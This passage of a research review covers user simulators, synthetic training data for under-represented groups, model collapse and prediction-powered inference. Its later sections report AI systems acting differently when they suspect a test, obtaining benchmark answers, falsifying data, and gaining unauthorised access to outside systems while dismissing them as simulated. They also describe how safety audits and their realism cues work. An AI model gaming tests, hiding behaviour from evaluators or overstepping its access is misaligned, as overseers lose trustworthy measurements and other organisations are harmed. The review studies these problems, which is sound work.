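The simulator can also become outdated during a single training run. As the assistant changes, it gives replies unlike those the recorded users saw, and it may learn to exploit the simulator's unrealistic reactions to them. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator. Short simulations limit the build-up of errors, but they also miss the later benefits of actions such as asking a clarifying question.

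Another limit is that the assistants were small. The experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, and a repeat on WildBench with 1.5-billion-parameter models produced the same ranking of simulators. Assistants this small have a lot of room to improve. A leading commercial model may already handle vague or impatient users, in which case a better simulator would improve it less.

Developers who have real conversations may not need a simulator at all. Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant by having it write the next reply in real conversations and rewarding only that reply. On WildBench, it won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the learned simulator, effectively a tie, and it beat all the assistants trained against role-playing simulators. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained against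 the learned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. That is a small gain for the work of building a simulator, and nobody has checked whether people notice the difference.

Learned simulators also tend to stray from their goals. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tested Suh and colleagues' simulator on 2,000 goals. Only 14.1% of its conversations covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic faults such as repetition, and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. For their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, the figure was 46.2%. They rewarded it for covering the goal and for fooling a classifier that separates real users from simulated ones. When the classifier stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns, so they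 retrained the classifier every 25 steps. *TRACER* (2026) similarly trains a simulator through whole conversations, rewarding it for following the course of a real one.

The simulator by Suh and colleagues scored only 14.1%, but training against it produced the assistant that people preferred. Its real opening messages may have kept it closer to the goal during training. Wandering may also do less harm in training for open-ended chat than in a test like τ-bench, where a good agent fails if the simulated user forgets one detail.

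### Simulators that supply their own reward

The judges in the training loop are expensive to run, and their scores may not reflect what users value. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) has the simulated user provide the reward as well. Before each message, the simulator writes a hidden note with the user's thoughts about the last reply and a rating from 1 to 5. The average rating over the conversation can replace the judge's score.

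WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes that the simulator learned from. The ratings therefore imitate another language model's guesses about real users.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and scored it on WildBench with Gemini as the judge:

| Simulator | Source of reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 28.8% |
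| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator | 40.5% |
| Learned, without notes | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Learned, with notes | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Learned, with notes | Simulator | 41.4% |

The clearest benefit of the simulator's own ratings is that they used less than half as much computing power as the judge's scores and worked about as well. The differences in quality are small, and results for some assistants varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points between repeated tests.

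Naous and colleagues found a much smaller advantage from learning from real users than Suh and colleagues did, though they describe the two sets of results as consistent. With a separate judge, their ordinary learned simulator beat role-playing by 0.8 points. In the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and real opening messages, the gap was 5.1 points. The newer simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, which may explain part of the difference.

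No people tried these assistants. The only human judgements were ratings that people had given in SimulatorArena's conversations, which were compared with the simulators' ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for the simulator used to train the assistants and 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. With a correlation that low, an assistant could raise its simulated ratings considerably without pleasing real users any more than before, as happened with the judges' scores in the earlier experiment.

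## Generated training examples for under-represented groups

Many AI systems sort inputs, such as skin photographs or customers' messages, and learn to do so from examples. If the training data contain few examples from some group, a developer can generate more, a technique called augmentation. Offenhuber gives the example of a developer who paints hats onto training pictures because a vision model doesn't recognise people in hats.

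Older methods added examples of under-represented groups without a generative model. Random oversampling repeats the rare examples, and SMOTE (2002) creates new ones partway between two real ones. For example, SMOTE might combine a 30-year-old customer who spent $50 and a 40-year-old who spent $70 into a 35-year-old who spent $60. Generative models can produce much more varied examples, but their errors can be harder to spot.

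### From a generator to a retrained model

Suppose the retailer wants a classifier to recognise refund requests from AAVE speakers. It would take these steps:

1. Train a generator on its own messages, or borrow a language model that someone else trained.
2. Condition the generator, which means telling it the group and usually the answer as well, such as an AAVE speaker who wants a refund.
3. Sample several thousand messages and discard the duplicates.
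4. Label each message. Most developers reuse the answer they asked for in step 2, though a person or a second model can label the messages instead.
5. Mix the generated messages with the real ones in some proportion.
6. Retrain the classifier, and compare the old and new versions on real messages.

Wrong labels enter at step 4. The generator may write a message that asks for an exchange, but the retailer will label it a refund request because that is what it asked the generator for. Offenhuber notes that generated collections are often too large for anyone to check in detail. If the retailer also sets some generated messages aside as a test, it will judge the classifier against labels with the same kind of error.

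Stereotypes enter at steps 2 and 3. The generator may exaggerate the dialect, as models do with character notes. A classifier trained on the exaggerated text may do no better with real customers who use the dialect's best-known features only occasionally. The generator may also link the dialect to a particular kind of request. If most of the generated AAVE customers are complaining, the classifier may learn to treat the dialect as a sign of a complaint. Kulynych and colleagues cite Kapania and co-authors' (2025) warning that such data can produce "caricatures" of minority groups.

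A large set of generated examples can also contain many near-duplicates. When NVIDIA generated 50,000 financial headlines in a single run, it removed 65% as near-duplicates, leaving about 17,500. It got more variety by generating headlines in rounds and showing the model the most unusual ones so far as examples.

### What the generator has to know

Kulynych and colleagues set out what augmentation has to achieve. Let θ_base be the model trained on the developer's own data, θ_aug the model trained on those data plus generated examples, and L_Q the error on the target population Q. Augmentation succeeds if

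L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base)

Whether generated examples can help an under-represented group depends mainly on what the generator learned from. In bootstrapped augmentation, the generator learns only from the developer's own data, so by the data-processing argument it can't add information about a group beyond what those data contain. It may reproduce or worsen the imbalance in the data. The generated examples can still help through regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidents of a small sample. According to Kulynych and colleagues, recent studies found that this augmentation did about as well as random oversampling and SMOTE, or modestly better.

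An external source can do more if it contains relevant information about the target population that the developer's data lack. Such a source could be another hospital's records, expert knowledge or a model trained on a wider range of data. The retailer's borrowed language model is an external source, though it may contain little information about how AAVE speakers write to shops. A generator with the wrong information can raise the error as easily as lower it.

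Finding out whether generated examples help requires labelled examples from the target group, which the developer is short of. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because testing a model takes fewer examples than training one. A developer might have hundreds of real cases when training would take thousands. With 300 real messages and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 10 points but not one of 2.

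The test also has to report accuracy for the group separately. Suppose AAVE speakers send 5% of the test messages, and augmentation lowers the classifier's accuracy on their messages by 10 points while raising it by 1 point on everyone else's. Overall accuracy rises by almost half a point, so a retailer that looked only at that figure would keep the change, even though it made the classifier less accurate for the AAVE speakers it was meant to help.

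### Generated medical images

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most thorough tests of augmentation on real patients' images. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, used diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. Each model could generate images for a chosen diagnosis and, in two of the study's three settings, also for a chosen hospital or type of patient.

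When the researchers generated images by hospital or type of patient, they made equal numbers for each group but kept the diagnoses in their original proportions. This prevents the generated images from linking a disease to one sex, but it also removes any such link that is real. They then trained a diagnostic model on a mix of real and generated images, choosing the proportions that worked best on validation data.

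| | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes | Detect five conditions | Tell 27 conditions apart |
| Labelled data from | Three hospitals | One American collection | Patients in Hawaii and California |
| Extra unlabelled images for the generator | 1.8 million, from the same three hospitals | None | Yes, including images from the new populations |
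| New population | Two other hospitals | A second American collection | Patients in Australia and Colombia |
| Generated share of training images | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Kulynych and colleagues cite this study as an example of augmentation that works because the generator had outside information. They say the generator was trained partly on unlabelled images from the deployment setting, but that is true only for the skin photographs.

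#### Tissue slides

Hospitals stain tissue differently, so a model trained at one can fail at another. At the new test hospital, the best model, which combined generated images with colour augmentation, was 48.5% more accurate in relative terms than a model trained without any augmentation. Most of that gain came from colour augmentation, which imitates staining differences by randomly changing the brightness and hue of real slides and takes very little compute. The best model was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour augmentation alone. If both figures are relative, colour augmentation by itself accounts for about nine-tenths of the improvement.

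The researchers also simulated a shortage of labels by cutting two of the three training hospitals to 1,000 or 100 labelled images each. Generated images narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the three hospitals, by 20 percentage points according to the main text and 30 according to the summary table. With only 1 to 10 labelled images, the method matched what the unaugmented model achieved with 1,000. But the generator had been trained on many unlabelled slides from those same hospitals, so this result is little evidence of how well the method would work for a hospital that has supplied no images.

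#### Chest X-rays

For X-rays, the researchers measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it. In the new collection, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031, so the gap must have fallen from about 0.07 to 0.04. Detection of an enlarged heart improved by 21.1%, while detection of a collapsed lung hardly changed.

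The gap between the racial groups with the best and worst results fell by 31.7% in the original collection. It could not be measured in the new collection, which has no race labels. Some groups in the test set were tiny, with only 30 people labeled American Indian or Alaska Native, and chance alone can give a group that small the best or worst result.

These X-ray results are some evidence against the view that augmentation needs outside information to work in a new population. The generator was not trained on images from the new collection or given anyone's sex or race. Its training data included some X-rays that the diagnostic model couldn't use because their diagnoses were uncertain, but these also came from the original collection. Even so, the gains were larger in the new collection than in the original one. Ktena and colleagues describe generated images as another form of regularisation,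 which fits this result. Kulynych and colleagues allow for such benefits but expect them to be limited when the population changes. The benefits were apparently still useful here, perhaps because a heart looks much the same on an X-ray from either collection. A retailer can't count on the same benefits if its new customers write differently from its existing ones.

#### Skin photographs

The skin test is closest to the problem of an under-represented group. The researchers removed images of male patients from the labelled American data until at most 100 remained, then measured high-risk sensitivity, the share of dangerous conditions such as melanoma that the model caught. The model trained with augmentation had 27.3% higher sensitivity among American patients and 63.5% higher sensitivity among Australian patients than one trained without it. The gap between the sexes in the Australian data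 shrank 7.5-fold. The sensitivity gains are relative, so a 63.5% rise could mean going from 40% to 65% or from 20% to 33%.

The Australian patients were only partly unobserved, because the generator was trained on unlabelled photographs of them. Those photographs contained information about their skin and about the lighting and cameras at their clinics, but not their diagnoses. The Australian data also contained a high proportion of men, so the generator had presumably been trained on many photographs of men, who were scarce in the labelled data. A retailer with unlabelled AAVE chats in its logs is in a similar position, but one with no AAVE chats shouldn't expect gains like these.

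The researchers report that generated images improved fairness across skin tones or left it unchanged. They could check this only on the American data because the other two collections do not record skin tone, so whether the method helps darker-skinned patients in a new country remains untested.

Three dermatologists each examined 488 generated images covering eight conditions. They considered half of the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended label 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists looking at real photographs. So the labels on the generated images were probably about as reliable as those on real photographs, at least for images good enough for a diagnosis.

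Ktena and colleagues think the generated images helped because they were especially typical. Among more than 15,000 real images, only five showed a melanoma that experts had diagnosed with high confidence, while the generator could produce as many clear examples as the researchers wanted. Typical images may well help a model recognize melanoma when the mix of diseases changes. They are less likely to help patients whose melanoma looks unusual, and an under-represented group could include many such patients.

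### Small gains and losses on real patients

Ktena and colleagues mention a minor decline in performance with generated images in the less skewed version of the skin test, where the scarce group still had up to 1,000 labelled images. They suggest that the model had stopped relying on patterns that happened to work in the original population. A hospital that serves only that population would be slightly worse off with the generated images.

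Simpler kinds of augmentation can improve average performance while making it worse for one group. In the same skin test, combining standard edits, such as rotating the pictures and changing their colours, improved predictions overall but made the model less fair. RandAugment, which applies random edits, made the model's internal representations of the American, Australian and Colombian images more alike than generated images did, but it didn't raise high-risk sensitivity among the Australians. Similar representations of two populations are therefore weak evidence that a model works on both.

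*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* tested data augmentation on intensive-care records. Its generator, HealthGen, learned only from a hospital database and then produced synthetic patient records with a different demographic mix. Adding these records to the training data made predictions fairer in some settings.

A fair result on familiar patients doesn't guarantee a fair result elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* examined models that use signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement didn't carry over to new populations. The study did not involve generated images, but it shows why a hospital that uses them should check the results for each group again on its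 own patients.

Ktena and colleagues also list ways a generator could do harm. It might fail to depict a disease in some kinds of patient, or depict it the same way every time. If it depicts the disease incorrectly, the diagnostic model will learn to make confident mistakes with those patients. A generator trained on only a few members of a group may also memorise their images and produce near-copies of them.

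### Training text written from personas

Developers of language models use personas to make generated text more varied. In 2024 Ge and co-authors introduced Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas derived from web text, and used them as starting points for training examples. Meyer and Corneil explain in *Designing Nemotron-Personas* that a model asked for 10,000 customer questions will write variations on what the same few imaginary people might ask. Giving it a retired electrician for one question and a graduate student for the next produces a wider range of questions. NVIDIA, where both work, uses its census-based personas this way in training data for conversation, tool use and refusing unsafe requests.

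Meyer and Corneil expect refusals learned from varied personas to work across different kinds of users. This is plausible, but they don't compare a model trained with personas to one trained without them. Greco and colleagues describe a test with simulated elderly users in Japan. The success rate of attempts to get unsafe answers fell from 6% to 0% after safety training. With 100 attempts, a true rate of 3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Because the users were simulated, the result also doesn't show how the model treats real elderly people.

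NTT DATA, a Japanese technology company, expanded 450 examples about Japanese law to more than 138,000, using NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-Japan* (2025) to vary them. Training on the expanded set raised the accuracy of tsuzumi 2, NTT's language model, from 15.3% to 79.3%.

These figures come from a report by Greco and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and are describing its own software. They call the measure "QA accuracy" but don't say what the questions were or who wrote them. This matters a great deal for a gain of 64 points, because if the test questions came from the same 450 examples or the same generator, the model could have learned their style and still do much worse on questions from real clients, as happened with generated dialects in DialectLLM. The starting score is also suspicious. Guessing on a four-option test would give 25%, so if the questions were multiple-choice, the original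 model was probably failing to answer in the required format, which a few dozen examples might have fixed.

It is also unclear how much the personas contributed. They can vary who is asking and why, but they contain no law, so the legal knowledge had to come from the 450 examples or from the model that expanded them. Separating these effects would take at least three training runs: one on the 450 originals, one on 138,000 examples written without personas, and one on the set NTT DATA used. All three would need the same test, with questions people had written independently.

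*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) is more careful about both points. It generates German legal questions directly from statutes, at graded levels of difficulty, and uses a language model to filter out the poor ones. Two open models trained on the questions improved on every held-out legal test without noticeably losing general ability. Because the statutes are an external statement of the law, the developer knows where the added information came from.

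Gains also tend to look more modest on public tests. Greco and colleagues describe a set of 300,000 generated database queries, of which about 96,500 passed checks by programs and language models. Training on those raised accuracy from 26.8% to 41.8% on BIRD, an established test of turning questions into queries. This is a large improvement that a program can verify. But these results concern legal text and database queries, not groups of people, and the retailer has no comparable check on dialect, so they are weak evidence that the method would help it.

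### How repeated generation loses rare cases

Developers sometimes train a generator on generated data, either deliberately or because generated text has spread across the web. Rare cases then tend to disappear, which is part of what researchers call model collapse. This loss can happen even if each generator perfectly reproduces the proportions in its training data.

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 real chats, two of which are in a rare dialect. A generator learns that the dialect makes up 0.2% of chats and writes 1,000 new ones, which replace the real chats as training data for the next generator. There is a 14% chance that none of the new chats is in the dialect. If that happens, the next generator has no examples of the dialect to learn from, so neither it nor any later generator can write it. The chance that the dialect has disappeared rises to about 54% after five rounds and 71% after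 ten. The shares of more common dialects also vary randomly from round to round, but those dialects are much less likely to disappear.

Real generators and quality filters make this worse because both favour typical output. If a filter passes 90% of ordinary chats but only 72% of those in the rare dialect, the dialect's share falls by a fifth in every round. After ten rounds, it is 11% of its original size.

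Gerstgrasser and co-authors (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. In the example, the two real chats then stay in the collection, so the dialect can't vanish. With the same biased filter, the dialect's share after ten rounds of adding 1,000 chats is 66% of its original share instead of 11%. Greco and colleagues also cite a large study in which rephrased web text made language model training more efficient when mixed with natural text, but not when used alone.

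Keeping the real data slows the loss without stopping it. After ten rounds, only one chat in eleven is real, and the dialect's share is still falling. The retailer could make up the shortfall by asking the generator for more chats in the dialect, but their variety would still depend on what the generator had learned from two real customers. It could also give the real chats more weight in training, if it still knows which ones they are. Ktena and colleagues recommend tagging every synthetic image that enters a database, so that later users can tell it from real ones.

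## When a model can tell that its users are simulated

A capable model may notice that a customer or an order database is simulated and act differently because of it. The test result can then be wrong even if the simulated customers ask for the same things real customers do.

Suppose the retailer's agent grants forbidden refunds in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It therefore grants forbidden refunds in 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6% of test conversations and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8% of real ones.

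In general,

deployment rate − test rate = (m_real − m_test) × (r − f)

where m_real and m_test are the misbehaviour rates when the model believes it is in real use or in a test, r is the share of tests it recognises, and f is the share of real use it mistakes for tests. Here the difference is 4 points × 0.55, or 2.2 points. If the model behaves the same either way, recognition does no harm. If it behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, the test exaggerates the problem.

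A model that gets better at spotting tests can appear to behave better. If the agent's next version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.4%, while the rate for real customers stays at 4.8%.

### How well models recognise tests

Needham and co-authors (2025) made the first systematic measurement, asking nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. Its own study of 12 newer models found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with the newest model from each commercial developer scoring highest in its family. If the example agent's ratings of tests and of real use followed bell curves of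 equal width, its AUC would be about 0.91, slightly higher than that of any of the 12.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the question directly. The answers also depended on which model had written the assistant's side of the conversation. Every judge found the transcripts with Claude as the assistant the most like real use.

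The tests that developers normally run are much easier to spot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of conversations from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mentioned obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. At those rates, the retailer's test would show about 1% misbehaviour instead of 4.8%.

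Researchers can also count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

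The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, except in jailbreak tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as on deployment prompts. The report warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that warning. Simple classifiers could use the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, yet more than 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of awareness. But test prompts also differ from real ones in wording and format, so the classifiers may have detected those differences rather than a belief about being tested.

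### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiment, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added only a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative. It comes from a single change, chosen because it looked the most telling, and the line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

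In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change them, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. What a model thinks a test is for may therefore matter more than whether it recognizes the test. For example, an agent that thinks it is being graded on persistence might push past a warning that it would heed in real use.

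All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated the wrong purpose. A developer who assumed that models always behave better when tested would correct these scores in the wrong direction.

Other researchers have changed the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses tests in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that it had been behaving better because it suspected a test, though suppressing these features could also affect its behaviour in other ways.

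A model that recognizes a test can also make the test a poor measure of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

Developers have responded by giving some results less weight. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025). Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model was so often aware of being tested.

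To correct a score, a developer needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that its users are simulated. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that this figure is missing for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But its system card gives little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

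### Simulated users in safety audits

Many of these transcripts come from automated audits. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, an auditor language model starts from a scenario and writes the user's messages and the results of the tested model's tool calls over many turns. A judge model then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or helping with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

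The judge also scores awareness from 1 to 10. According to the instructions printed in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a model gets a 10 if it says it is in a safety test and explains how it knows, unless the auditor has already told it. A model that notices but says nothing gets a low score.

Simulated users write differently from people. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make their messages more realistic using models that imitate WildChat users. The individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but the full audits did not. The remaining clues were the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations developed over several turns. A learned simulator that writes exactly like a customer would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

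Showing the tested model realistic instructions, tools and code helps more. By default, the auditor has to invent them. When researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme supplied them from real deployments, the audits' average win rate in a realism comparison rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on their tasks did not change significantly. Either recognising the audits had little effect on cheating, or the audits were still too easy to recognise for an effect to show.

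Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added further measures, including a filter that flags implausible actions by the auditor. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A well-informed model can therefore suspect a test from the task alone, even when the details are convincing. Filtering out every suspicious scenario would also remove many of the situations the audit is meant to examine.

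### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of simulated users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how common each will be after release.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real traffic. In the refund example, either rate gives a misbehaviour rate of 4.8%, so recognition would no longer distort the result.

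The forecasts were useful but inexact. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was on using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been technical differences between the test system and the live one, which could affect the model even if it did not recognise them.

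Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools and gave it access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use. A judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those resources. OpenAI reports a rate of 42.6% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

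Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown signs of awareness. Awareness that Astra put into words therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness still might.

The method needs real conversations, and the retailer has no usable ones from AAVE speakers. The retailer could use public conversations instead, as Williams and colleagues did with WildChat, though their forecasts were then typically off by a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. The method also can't show how a customer would respond to the new agent's reply, because the real conversation ends before that point.

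### When a model takes real surroundings for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines the opposite mistake. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

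In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise real systems, but it explained the evidence away during the task.

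Anthropic also reran the model from two points in the record with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. At one of them, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from following its original route. The model may therefore have talked of a simulation partly as an excuse to continue, in which case correcting its belief would not have been enough to correct its behaviour.

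Some of the other incidents don't fit this pattern. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, though reruns suggest it stopped partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company and assumed it had permission.

Anthropic then recreated the conditions in simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but concluded that whoever it met there was a bot or an actor. A language model had in fact written the human messages.

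Test failures matter even when the model correctly recognised the simulation, because it may also mistake real use for simulation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and 30% of those it takes to be simulated, and mistakes 5% of real use for simulation. Its misbehaviour rate in real use is then 2.45%, and about three-fifths of that comes from the mistaken cases. A developer who dismissed the test failures would expect a rate of only 1%.

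The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar simulated exercise. Astra attacked systems outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behavior. The effect of the instructions is easier to interpret because the setting was simulated in both versions.

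Training in simulations may encourage the mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so its models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that a website or application was fake. This behaviour became less common during training. Anthropic found no definite cause for the incident.

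Anthropic found that a different mix of training environments reduced biased reasoning. Some of its environments contain impossible tasks and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Starting from a half-trained version of Mythos 5, Anthropic added more environments designed to teach such limits. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher is worse, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so the improvement could be smaller in real deployment.

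## Correcting a stand-in with a small real sample

Suppose the retailer wants to know what share of its customers would let an AI agent handle a refund. A language model answers as each of 10,000 customers in the retailer's records, and 62% of its answers are yes. The retailer then interviews 200 other customers, chosen at random from the same records, and has the model answer as each of them too. The model answers yes for 61% of the 200, but only 52% of the people do. The model's figure is therefore 9 points too high for these 200, and subtracting 9 from 62 gives an estimate of 53%.

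Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. As a formula, it is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ ŷ_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − ŷ_j)

Here ŷ is the model's answer for a person (1 for yes, 0 for no), y is the person's own answer, N is the number of people for whom there is only a simulated answer, and n is the number interviewed. If the model's answers are too high by b on average across all customers, the first term is too high by about b and the second term is about −b. These cancel whatever the size of b, so even a bad simulator doesn't bias the estimate.

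The interviews alone would have given 52%, so the simulator changes the estimate by only one point. The model's share of yes answers was slightly lower for the 200 than for the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to include a few too many reluctant customers.

Both groups have to represent the target population. If the retailer had used a persona population with too many young people, and the model had answered yes for 66% of them, the estimate would be 57%, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The method also needs a simulated answer for each person interviewed. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) develops a related method for invented people with no real counterpart, but it still needs some real data from the target population.

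### When the correction saves interviews

The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n

and the variance from interviews alone is Var(y)/n. Simulated answers are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The method then saves interviews if the differences between people and model vary less than people's answers do. A model that is 9 points too high for everyone would be excellent for this purpose, while one with the right average but random individual answers would be useless.

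A developer can also give the simulator less weight by multiplying every ŷ by a number λ between 0 and 1. With the best λ and a very large N, the variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's. For the retailer's 200 interviews, the standard errors would be:

| Correlation | Interviews alone | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight | Interviews needed to match the best weight |
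|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 points | 4.4 points | 3.5 points | 208 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.8 points | 309 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 points | 2.3 points | 2.2 points | 537 |

If the correlation between simulated and real answers is below about 0.5, giving the simulator full weight is worse than ignoring it. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of about 0.2. At that level, even with the best weight, adding the simulator to 200 interviews would give only as much precision as 208 interviews alone.

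Gains in practice have been about that small. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the method on a diet survey and two American opinion questions, with 100 human answers each. Without correction, four ways of simulating answers missed the true averages by 35 to 86%. With the best λ, the errors fell to between 3 and 5%. But 100 random people and no simulator would also have given an unbiased estimate, so most of the improvement came from the human answers. Adding the simulator helped as much as surveying 1 to 7 more people, or 14 in the best single case. The best λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, and giving the simulator full weight hurt the estimate as much as losing about a third of the human sample or more.

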